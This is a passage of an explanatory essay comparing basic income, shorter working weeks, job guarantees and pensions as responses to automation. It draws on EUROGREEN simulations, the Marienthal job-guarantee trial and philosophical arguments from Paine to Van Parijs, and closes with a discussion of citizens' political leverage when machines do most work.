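The model represents faster automation by making large labour-saving improvements more likely from 2023. By 2050 this raises unemployment by 1.5 percentage points and the public deficit by 0.8 points of GDP, and lowers the labour share by 2.3 points. Output per head is about the same as with slower automation. People in the hypothetical country that became 25% more productive could choose between more goods and more free time, but in this model faster automation mostly means fewer jobs, because demand doesn't grow enough to use the extra capacity. The policies therefore help partly by giving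 people more money to spend.

### What each policy does by 2050

The simulated basic income is €5,580 a year, or €465 a month, and replaces or reduces other benefits. It goes only to working-age adults. The shorter-week policy cuts weekly hours from 35 to 30 over five years without changing weekly pay, so hourly pay rises by about 17%.

Under the job guarantee, the government hires up to 300,000 unemployed people a year at the minimum wage to provide services or do environmental work. This yearly limit is about 1% of the French labour force, but the number of people in the programme grows over time. A yearly wealth tax helps to pay for the basic income and the job guarantee. Its rate rises with their cost, to a maximum of 5%.

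| Policy | Unemployment, 2050 | Gini coefficient (0–100) | Public deficit, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 13% | 35.2 | about 1.5 |
| Basic income and wealth tax | 11.6% | 31.3 | about 6 |
| 30-hour week | 9.6% | 32.5 | lower than with no policy |
| Job guarantee and wealth tax | 5.6% | 29.0 | about 6 |

The unemployment and deficit figures for the no-policy case are approximate. *Feasible Alternatives to Green Growth*, by D'Alessandro, Cieplinski and colleagues, reports 11.4% unemployment and a 0.7% deficit in 2050 from an earlier version of the model. The figures here add the effects of faster automation to those results.

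The basic income reduces inequality soonest, because everyone of working age receives it from the start. The job guarantee reduces inequality more as the programme grows. The wealth tax reaches its 5% limit in 2027 with the basic income and in 2047 with the job guarantee, and after that the government has to borrow to cover the rest of the cost. On these figures, the deficit rises by about 4.5% of GDP, although D'Alessandro and colleagues call the increase mild.

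### Which results follow from the assumptions

The job guarantee lowers unemployment almost by definition, since the people the government hires are no longer unemployed. The simulation can't show whether the state could find useful work for so many people or supervise them.

The result for the shorter week depends more on economic theory. With 13% unemployment, 87 of every 100 people in the labour force have jobs. Doing the same total hours of work in 30-hour weeks would take 101.5 people, so full work-sharing would leave nobody unemployed. In the model, unemployment is still 9.6%. One reason is probably that industries choose labour-saving technology when labour becomes more expensive. Another is that lower unemployment draws in people who had not been looking for work.

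Even so, the shorter week does better in the model than in most of the evidence from past reforms. In *Policy Responses to Labour-Saving Technologies* (2023), an earlier draft of the French study, D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues explain that the private sector pays for the higher hourly wages. Employees and new recruits spend their wages, which supports sales, and the government collects more tax without spending anything. But Carry and colleagues estimated that France's 35-hour week would have reduced employment by 4% at the firms that had to adopt it if the government had not cut payroll taxes. A 4% fall from 87 jobs would leave 83.5 and raise unemployment to 16.5%, which would put the shorter week last in the table. These figures are not a forecast either, because comparisons between firms miss some of the jobs that higher spending creates across the economy.

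The French model leaves out an important possibility, that people who receive a basic income may want to work less. In the model, people join the labour force when unemployment falls, but the payment itself doesn't lead anyone to leave it. Suppose it led four of every 100 people in the labour force to stop working or looking for work, about the same as the fall in employment in the Texas and Illinois trial. The effect would then depend on whether employers could replace the people who left.

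| Basic income in 2050 | Labour force | Jobs | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 100 | 88.4 | 11.6% |
| Four people leave and unemployed people fill any vacancies | 96 | 88.4 | 7.9% |
| Four people leave their jobs and nobody replaces them | 96 | 84.4 | 12.1% |

If unemployed people fill the vacancies, unemployment is lower under the basic income than under the shorter week, although the basic income creates no extra jobs. If nobody replaces the people who leave, unemployment is only slightly higher than in the simulation, but output and tax revenue fall by roughly 4.5%. The unemployment rate is therefore a poor way to compare a policy that creates jobs with one that lets people manage without a job. Daruich and Fernández found large welfare losses from a basic income in a model where people's work and skills determine output. EUROGREEN starts with a surplus of workers, so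 losing a few matters much less.

The wealth tax also makes it hard to separate the effects of the policies, because it reduces inequality by itself and accompanies the basic income and the job guarantee but not the shorter week. Some of the basic income's 1.2-point advantage over the shorter week in the Gini coefficient must therefore come from the tax. At 5% a year, the tax takes the whole return on savings that earn 5%, so owners would have a strong reason to move or hide their wealth. The 2023 draft mentions offshore accounts, but the simulations include no foreign economy to which owners could move their wealth. If half the wealth escaped the tax, the basic income would lose half its wealth-tax revenue for most of the period and could do worse than the shorter week on inequality as well as on the deficit. The shorter week would also do worse if firms moved production abroad to avoid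 the higher hourly pay.

Most of the unemployment in these scenarios would exist even without faster automation. The unemployment rate would be 11.4% without it and about 13% with it, and the job guarantee removes several times as much unemployment as faster automation adds. The simulations therefore compare remedies for a chronic shortage of jobs that automation makes slightly worse. We can learn little from them about an economy in which machines replace a large share of workers.

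### Combining the policies

D'Alessandro and colleagues also simulated the policies in combination, always with the wealth tax. Where several combinations share a range in the table, the range covers all their results.

| Combination | Unemployment, 2050 | Gini coefficient | Labour share | Public deficit, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income, job guarantee | 2.8–5.0% | 27.5–28.5 | 66.7% | 11 |
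| Job guarantee, 30-hour week | 2.8–5.0% | 27.5–28.5 | 76.6% | 2.3–3.7 |
| Basic income, 30-hour week | about 8.5% | 27.5–28.5 | 72.8% | 2.3–3.7 |
| All three | 2.8–5.0% | 25.9 | 76.7% | 7.3 |

Combining the basic income with the job guarantee is expensive because both rely on the same wealth tax, which still can't exceed 5%. Adding the shorter week lowers the deficit from 11% to 7.3% of GDP because private employers provide some of the jobs that the state would otherwise fund, and the higher wage bill brings in more tax. For the same reasons, the job guarantee and the shorter week look like the best value of the four combinations. But if the shorter week reduced employment, the state would have to hire more people, and the pair could cost more than a job guarantee alone.

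A country that produces all it can has to choose between a shorter week and a basic income, as the 25% example showed. The simulated country mostly avoids this choice because it has unemployed people who can produce more when demand rises. At 3% or 5% unemployment, few of them would be left, and they might lack the skills employers need. *Feasible Alternatives to Green Growth* reports an earlier simulation of a job guarantee with a 30-hour week, in which highly skilled workers became scarce and their pay rose faster than everyone else's.

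### What it would take to add the pension age

D'Alessandro and colleagues did not simulate a lower pension age, and their model, as documented, would need changes to do so. It divides the population into ages 0 to 14, 15 to 44, 45 to 64, and 65 or over, and treats everyone in the oldest group as a pensioner. A retired 63-year-old counts as inactive, like a student or a parent at home.

To compare a pension age of 60 with the other policies, the modellers would have to split the group aged 45 to 64 into single years of age and separate the pension age from the retirement age. They would need each person's contribution record and a rule for who retires when a pension becomes available, based on their health, wages and savings. They would also have to decide whether workers, employers or owners of capital pay for the extra pensions.

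Even with those additions, a demand-driven model would probably make early retirement look better than it is. Pensioners would keep spending, so firms would still want to produce nearly as much and fill most of the vacancies with unemployed people. Governments expected this in the 1970s and 1980s, but youth employment did not rise when older people left work. A fair comparison would let firms leave posts empty or install machines when someone retires, and would track which jobs unemployed people could do.

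### Women's time and pay in Italy

If weekly pay falls with hours, a basic income could make up some of the loss. *Narrowing women's time and income gaps* (Cieplinski, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) simulates a shorter working week together with a basic income, using an Italian version of the EUROGREEN model that runs to 2040. The working week falls from 40 hours to 30 over ten years, with no compensating rise in hourly pay, and everyone aged 15 or over receives a basic income of €3,500 a year. Before tax, that replaces all the pay lost by someone who earned €14,000 a year, and half the pay lost by someone who earned €28,000.

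Cieplinski and colleagues compared this with a *care income* of €5 for each hour of unpaid work, such as childcare, cooking or cleaning. A woman aged 25 to 44 with little education and no job would receive about €7,000 a year for 1,400 hours, while a low-skilled employed man aged 45 to 64 would get about €2,060. The simulation gives each group its average hours from a national survey of how people spend their time, but a real government would have trouble checking those hours.

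Each scheme costs about €180 billion a year. The government pays for it by ending several existing benefits and raising income tax rates from 23–43% to 35–65%. Some unemployed people with few skills gain little or nothing, because the new payment mainly replaces benefits they already had.

The survey also suggests that, with ten fewer hours of paid work, men aged 25 to 44 would do about 2 hours and 40 minutes more unpaid work and gain over seven hours of leisure. Women of the same age would do about five hours more unpaid work and gain only about five hours of leisure. The shorter week also helps more women find jobs, but an extra hour of paid work replaces less than an hour of unpaid work, so women who take those jobs have less leisure than before. Women did 69% of all unpaid work in 2010, and under either scheme they still do about 66.5% in 2040.

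The care income raises women's share of total income much more than the basic income does. But it pays people more if they stay at home, and Cieplinski and colleagues assume this makes them less likely to look for a job. Women's unemployment falls sharply when the care income starts, almost entirely because fewer women are looking for work. Men take most of the new jobs at first, and their wages rise faster. Neither scheme narrows the wage gap between men and women.

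Cieplinski and colleagues deliberately made a pessimistic assumption about how the care income affects people's willingness to work, since pilots have not settled how such payments affect it. They assumed that the basic income has no effect, because people receive it whether or not they have a job. That leaves out the income effect, so the comparison probably favours the basic income on employment. In the main results, the care income does worse in the labour market largely because it is the only one of the two payments that can discourage work in the model.

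### The Marienthal job guarantee

No country has tried the job guarantee in the French simulation, but the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl ran a small one from October 2020 to March 2024. The town includes Marienthal, where sociologists in the 1930s documented how mass unemployment after a factory closure left people apathetic and isolated. Kasy and Lehner helped the public employment service design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

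Every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months could join. After about eight weeks of training, participants either took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly residents. They earned at least the minimum wage in their industry's collective agreement, about €1,500 a month in 2020. They could refuse a job without losing unemployment benefit, but nobody did. Of the 112 people who qualified over the whole period, 45 found work at the social enterprise, 22 in subsidised jobs elsewhere and 13 in ordinary jobs without a subsidy.

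Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by age, health, time out of work and other characteristics, then randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months earlier. The early starters soon had higher incomes and more financial security than those still waiting. Their days had more structure, and they reported more social contact and a stronger sense of being valued, but their physical health hardly changed.

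Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns to find out whether the programme took jobs from other people. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise. If every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3% to 4.5%. The comparison could have detected a rise that large, but it could have missed displacement on a smaller scale. People also did not seem to stop looking for work while they waited to qualify, since the short-term unemployed found jobs faster than those in the comparison towns.

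Estimates of the cost have become less favourable. INET Oxford's *Universal job guarantee boosts wellbeing & eliminates long-term unemployment* (2023) forecast that the programme would cost slightly less per person than unemployment benefits. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, the version a journal accepted in February 2026, puts the cost at €237 per participant per month and the rise in participants' income at €102. The public therefore paid about €2.30 for each extra euro participants received. Whether that is good value depends on what their improved wellbeing is worth.

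At that price, a programme for two million people in France would cost under €6 billion a year, or about 0.2% of GDP. The simulated job guarantee raises the deficit by more than 20 times as much, even with a wealth tax. One likely reason is that Marienthal's participants were already unemployed, so the state saved on their benefits. In the French simulation, falling unemployment also attracts people who had not been looking for work, and hiring them saves little or nothing in benefits. The 2023 draft cites US estimates of between 1.25% and about 3% of GDP.

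Finding suitable work for two million participants would also be harder than finding it for 62. Marienthal's organisers could fit each job to one person's health, skills and family duties, and the town had enough useful tasks that nobody else was doing. A national programme might run short of such tasks, or start to replace gardeners and carers who already had jobs.

Results from a larger Austrian programme are somewhat reassuring. It gave long-term unemployed people aged 50 or over up to two years of fully subsidised work. In *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026) compared people on either side of the age limit. Two years after the programme ended, participation had raised the share in unsubsidised jobs by 43 percentage points, mostly at new firms and in new industries. Ahammer and colleagues found no sign that other workers lost out. A temporary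 job guarantee may therefore be a better route back to work than an early pension for someone who loses a job at 55, as long as employers still need people.

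## What does each policy assume about who should receive output?

A shorter working week and a job guarantee both keep the wage as people's main claim on output. A public pension gives a share to people who have reached a certain age and, usually, paid contributions. A basic income goes to every member of society, including people who could work but prefer not to. Its supporters therefore have to explain why such people should live on what others produce. Their answers depend on how much output still comes from other people's work.

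### Paine's national fund

Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* (1797) proposed a national fund that would pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. The plan was not a basic income, because it paid nothing between the grant at 21 and the pension, but supporters of basic income still draw on its argument.

Paine argued that since nobody made the earth, it belonged to everyone in its natural state. A farmer who clears a field owns the improvement but not the ground, and because nobody can separate the two, he owes the community a rent. Payments from this rent would compensate people for their lost share of the land, which is why Paine called them "a right, and not a charity".

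The fund would collect the rent when owners died. Paine put England's capital at £1.3 billion and assumed that all of it passed to new owners every 30 years, or about £43 million a year. He would take a tenth of every estate, in line with his estimate that cultivation had multiplied the value of land by ten. He would take about another tenth where there were no direct heirs. That would raise £5.7 million a year, enough to pay 400,000 people over 50 and 90,000 people turning 21, with a little left for younger people who were blind or disabled.

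He included money and goods as well as land, for a different reason. He argued that nobody can get rich alone on an island, so people who accumulate more than their own hands produce owe part of it to society. This reasoning applies to robot factories as well as farms.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) similarly argue that AI developers rely on knowledge people have accumulated over centuries and on the work of miners, teachers and taxpayers today, so they owe all these people a material benefit. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who merely receive a public benefit do not usually have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies process public knowledge on an industrial scale to make money, rather than merely receiving it.

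This argument doesn't settle how much the companies owe, or whether they should pay in cash, free services or open research. It also applies less clearly to people who have contributed little, such as young children. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the claim may cover everyone only if humanity owns natural resources in common, as Paine thought. They add that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so benefiting everyone is the best practical approach.

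Both arguments apply across national borders. Paine thought the earth belonged to the whole human race, but most basic income proposals cover only a country's residents or citizens. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that even $100 a year for each of the world's 7.9 billion people would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021.

### Should society pay people who choose not to work?

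*Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013) reprints the main texts in a dispute that began with the example of surfers. The American philosopher John Rawls held that a just society makes its least advantaged members as well off as possible. If income alone determines who is least advantaged, that group includes a man who surfs all day off Malibu and earns nothing.

Rawls avoided this result by counting leisure as an advantage too. If a standard working day is eight hours, a worker has 16 hours for everything else and the surfer has 24. Rawls would treat the surfer's extra eight hours as equal in value to what the least advantaged full-time worker has. If that worker earns €1,600 a month, the surfer counts as equally well off and has no claim to public money. Rawls added that society must then make sure people can find worthwhile work.

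The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied in 1991 with a story about two equally talented people, Crazy and Lazy. Crazy wants a high income and works hard for it, while Lazy prefers free time. Each has a right to half of the land, but Crazy wants to farm all of it. If each half is worth €300 a month in rent, Crazy should pay €600 into a fund that pays €300 to each of them. Lazy then has an income without working, but he lives on the value of his own share of the land.

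Taxes on land and inherited wealth would not fund much of a basic income. Van Parijs estimated that gifts and inheritances came to between 10% and 15% of national income, and taxing them heavily would leave people less reason to save. He therefore added jobs to the things people should share.

Employers often pay more than is needed to fill a job because they want to keep or motivate trained staff. Suppose a job pays €3,000 a month and an equally skilled unemployed person would do it for €2,200. The employee receives an extra €800 a month just for holding the job, which Van Parijs calls an *employment rent*. If 90 out of 100 people have such jobs, an equal share of the rents is €720 each. Nobody can auction every job to find its rent, so he would tax wages instead. He concluded that, unlike surfers, people with attractive jobs (himself included) take more than their fair share.

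The economist David Piachaud objects that Van Parijs ignores the difference between people who can't find a job and people who don't want one. A reply on the website of BIEN, the basic income network, rejects his argument.

The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar raises a harder problem. Suppose there are four plots of land, and Crazy would farm three if she were alone, while Lazy would farm one. If each owns two, she has to rent her third from Lazy, who would not have farmed it. He is then better off than he would be without her, while she is worse off than she would be without him, a relation van Donselaar calls parasitic.

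Stuart White, a political theorist, argued in 1997 that people who willingly enjoy the benefits of cooperation should contribute to it if they can. A reasonable number of hours of socially useful work could be enough, even if it is worth less than what they receive, because requiring equal value would penalise people with little talent. By this standard, natural resources can fund a basic income, because nobody's work created them. But jobs and most inherited wealth exist only because people cooperate, so White would share their value only among people who contribute.

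Widerquist answers that reciprocity also applies to owners, who owe compensation for obliging everyone else to keep off the natural resources they claim.

### What changes when machines do the work

White's objection has force as long as hospitals still need nurses. Birnbaum (2011) describes a related objection in *Should surfers be ostracized?*. A basic income is affordable only if enough people keep working. If most people equally dislike some necessary task, those who avoid it are free to do so only because others do it. Higher pay can at least partly compensate the people who do the task.

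Korinek and Juelfs accept more unfairness than White would. The planner in their model has the most productive people work longest but gives everyone the same income. A surgeon would therefore be worse off than someone whose work is no longer worth doing. White could accept this only if the other person could no longer contribute anything useful.

Under full automation, most of the dispute disappears. Without a standard working day, the surfer would have no more leisure than anyone else, so Rawls's reason for refusing him would no longer apply. White's duty to contribute applies only to people who are able to, and machines would do the productive work. Van Parijs could no longer tax employment rents, but the machines and natural resources he also wanted to share would produce all the output. Van Donselaar's objection weakens too, because Lazy would have a use for his share of the machines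 even if he never worked.

A simpler argument for basic income is that most people would need it, since they would have no other income. Growiec and colleagues think some form of basic income may become necessary under full or nearly full automation.

The people who built or paid for the machines would still have a claim. White imagines five people on a desert island who build machines and then die. Five newcomers later find the machines, and White would let them share the machines equally, even if some refused to work, because nobody alive had built them. But when full automation arrives, many of the builders will be alive. Paine's method suits this case because owners would keep their machines for life and the fund would take its share from their heirs.

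A shorter week could not distribute income under full automation, because there would be hardly any wages to preserve. A contributory pension could continue for people who had worked before then, but children born later would never build a contribution record.

### Carers, unemployed people and those who die young

The next table returns to the hypothetical country where hourly productivity rises by 25%. It shows what different people gain if the country uses the whole increase for one policy. The pension requires contributions, and the basic income starts at birth.

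| | 32-hour week | Pension from 56 instead of 65 | Basic income of €5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from 20 to the pension age, dies at 85 | 16,560 hours off | 9 more years of retirement | €425,000 |
| Works from 20, dies at 40 | 7,360 hours off | nothing | €200,000 |
| Works from 20 to 50, then finds no job, dies at 85 | 11,040 hours off | a pension 9 years sooner | €425,000 |
| Cares for relatives without pay, dies at 85 | nothing | nothing | €425,000 |

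A government can fill some of these gaps by counting years of care as pension contributions, or by paying a pension to the family of someone who dies early. A shorter week could also help an unpaid carer if her partner used his day off to share the care. It could help an unemployed person if employers hired more people, but past cuts in hours mostly did not lead employers to do so.

People who died young fared worst under Paine's plan. He estimated that each year about 220,000 people died in England and only about 100,000 turned 21. So more than half of the people born with a right to the land would have died before receiving anything for it.

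A basic income reaches everyone in the table, but equal payments don't give people equal freedom. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, also in the anthology, argues that it best serves healthy adults with no one else to look after. A disabled person may need more money to get around, and a mother who wants a job must first find childcare. Anderson prefers social insurance, in which people who can work support those who can't and those who care for them. She would put education and health care before the freedom to be idle.

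### Who decides when people are free?

A basic income lets each person decide when to work less, as long as an employer will agree to the hours. Many of the workers in the Texas and Illinois trial already wanted different hours. With a shorter week, the law or a union agreement sets the number of hours, and the employer often helps choose which day people get off. A lower pension age puts all the extra free time at the end of working life, unless people can draw part of their pension earlier.

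Leaving the choice to individuals has a drawback, because free time is worth more when friends and family are free too. A nurse who takes Fridays off may spend them alone unless the rest of her town has Fridays off as well.

A politician writing in Green European Journal supports both a shorter week and a basic income, but objects to four-day weeks that require people to maintain their output, because fitting five days' work into four leaves no time to chat at the water cooler. They suggest cutting the standard week by 15 minutes every year instead, which would reduce it from 40 hours to 32 over 32 years. Meanwhile, a basic income would protect people from having to take "any job".

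### Is work worth more than its pay?

Many people get companionship, routine and status from their jobs as well as money. Korinek and Juelfs point out that people with a basic income could still work for these reasons, even if a machine could do the job better. They then ask when society should encourage people to work if they would rather not.

One reason to encourage people to work would be that their work benefits others. For example, a country where people have satisfying jobs may be more politically stable. Another would be that people misjudge what is good for them, as when someone who spends his days alone would be happier with a job. But both reasons can also count against work. Commuters slow each other down, and some people work long hours when they would be happier at home.

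Korinek and Juelfs derive the best subsidy for work from these effects. In simplified form, with everything valued in money and pay left out, it is

subsidy per hour = benefit to others + benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects

Suppose an hour of a packer's work is worth €2 to other people, and the companionship and routine it gives her are worth €4 to her, but she thinks they are worth only €1. The best subsidy is then €5 an hour. If she thought they were worth €8, the government should instead tax her work at €2 an hour.

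Nobody can measure these amounts reliably, and people disagree about them. Korinek and Juelfs therefore oppose making benefits conditional on work, and expect society to find better ways to provide what people now get from their jobs. They cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85% of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work, and suggest that such people could stop working, receive less than their full pay and be no worse off. That may overstate how many would be glad to stop, since a bored employee can still value her colleagues.

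Korinek and Juelfs also compare unemployment, which often causes psychological suffering, with retirement, which makes people happier on average. They attribute part of the difference to the belief that retired people have earned their rest, and they think society could come to see life without work in the same way. However, most retired people expected to stop working and have a secure income, so changing beliefs may not be enough. The evidence on health after retirement is also mixed.

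People with prestigious jobs may find it hardest to stop. *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* (Hills, 2026) cites a Swedish study that found more signs of depression among retirees who had based their self-esteem on their job performance. In a study of more than 3,000 Chinese retirees, former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers, though less so if they stayed socially active. Hills wants AI companies to fund community service and paid care so that displaced workers have somewhere they are needed. These studies show that some people struggle even when they have enough money, but retirees in their sixties are an imperfect guide to how people would live if they had never expected a career.

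The Green European Journal article cites a study that found people get the full health and wellbeing benefits of paid work from eight hours a week. If that is right, a fifth of today's 40-hour week would be enough, provided everyone got some work. That would be a reason to share the remaining work widely even if a basic income already covered people's living costs.

### What power do people have without jobs?

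Workers can strike, and governments need their taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. If machines do the work, a strike no longer threatens anyone, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. People could be comfortable on a basic income and still lose their influence over what the economy produces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the same loss of leverage in rich countries. It also quotes Amodei's suspicion that even a large basic income would be only "a small part of a solution".

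*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, compares such governments to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil. It claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, but this is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Many citizens of those two monarchies live fairly well but have little political power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on workers.

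*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, because people could still vote to regulate AI. Pensioners can't strike either, but governments are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote. However, today's pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect pensions of their own. No country has tested whether votes are enough when hardly anybody works.

A basic income can give workers more bargaining power under partial automation, because a packer who can live for a few months without wages can stay on strike longer. It would lose this effect under full automation, when refusing to work would put no pressure on anyone.

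Some supporters of shared ownership would therefore give people something other than their work to withhold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that states give every citizen a key to a share of computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease to others. If the keys controlled most of a country's computers, citizens could shut down much of the economy by refusing to use their keys. But, as with strikers today, those who needed the income to buy food couldn't hold out for long. The threat would also fail if companies could build enough computers that didn't need a key.

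Universal basic capital gives people an income from capital, but nothing they can withhold, as workers can withhold their labour. They would need shareholder votes to have a say in what companies do, and if a public fund held the shares, its managers might cast those votes for them. A public shareholding may be harder to abolish than a tax, but owners still depend on the state to enforce their claims. Kulveit and colleagues point out that property can be seized, so shared ownership would protect people only while they could hold their government to account.
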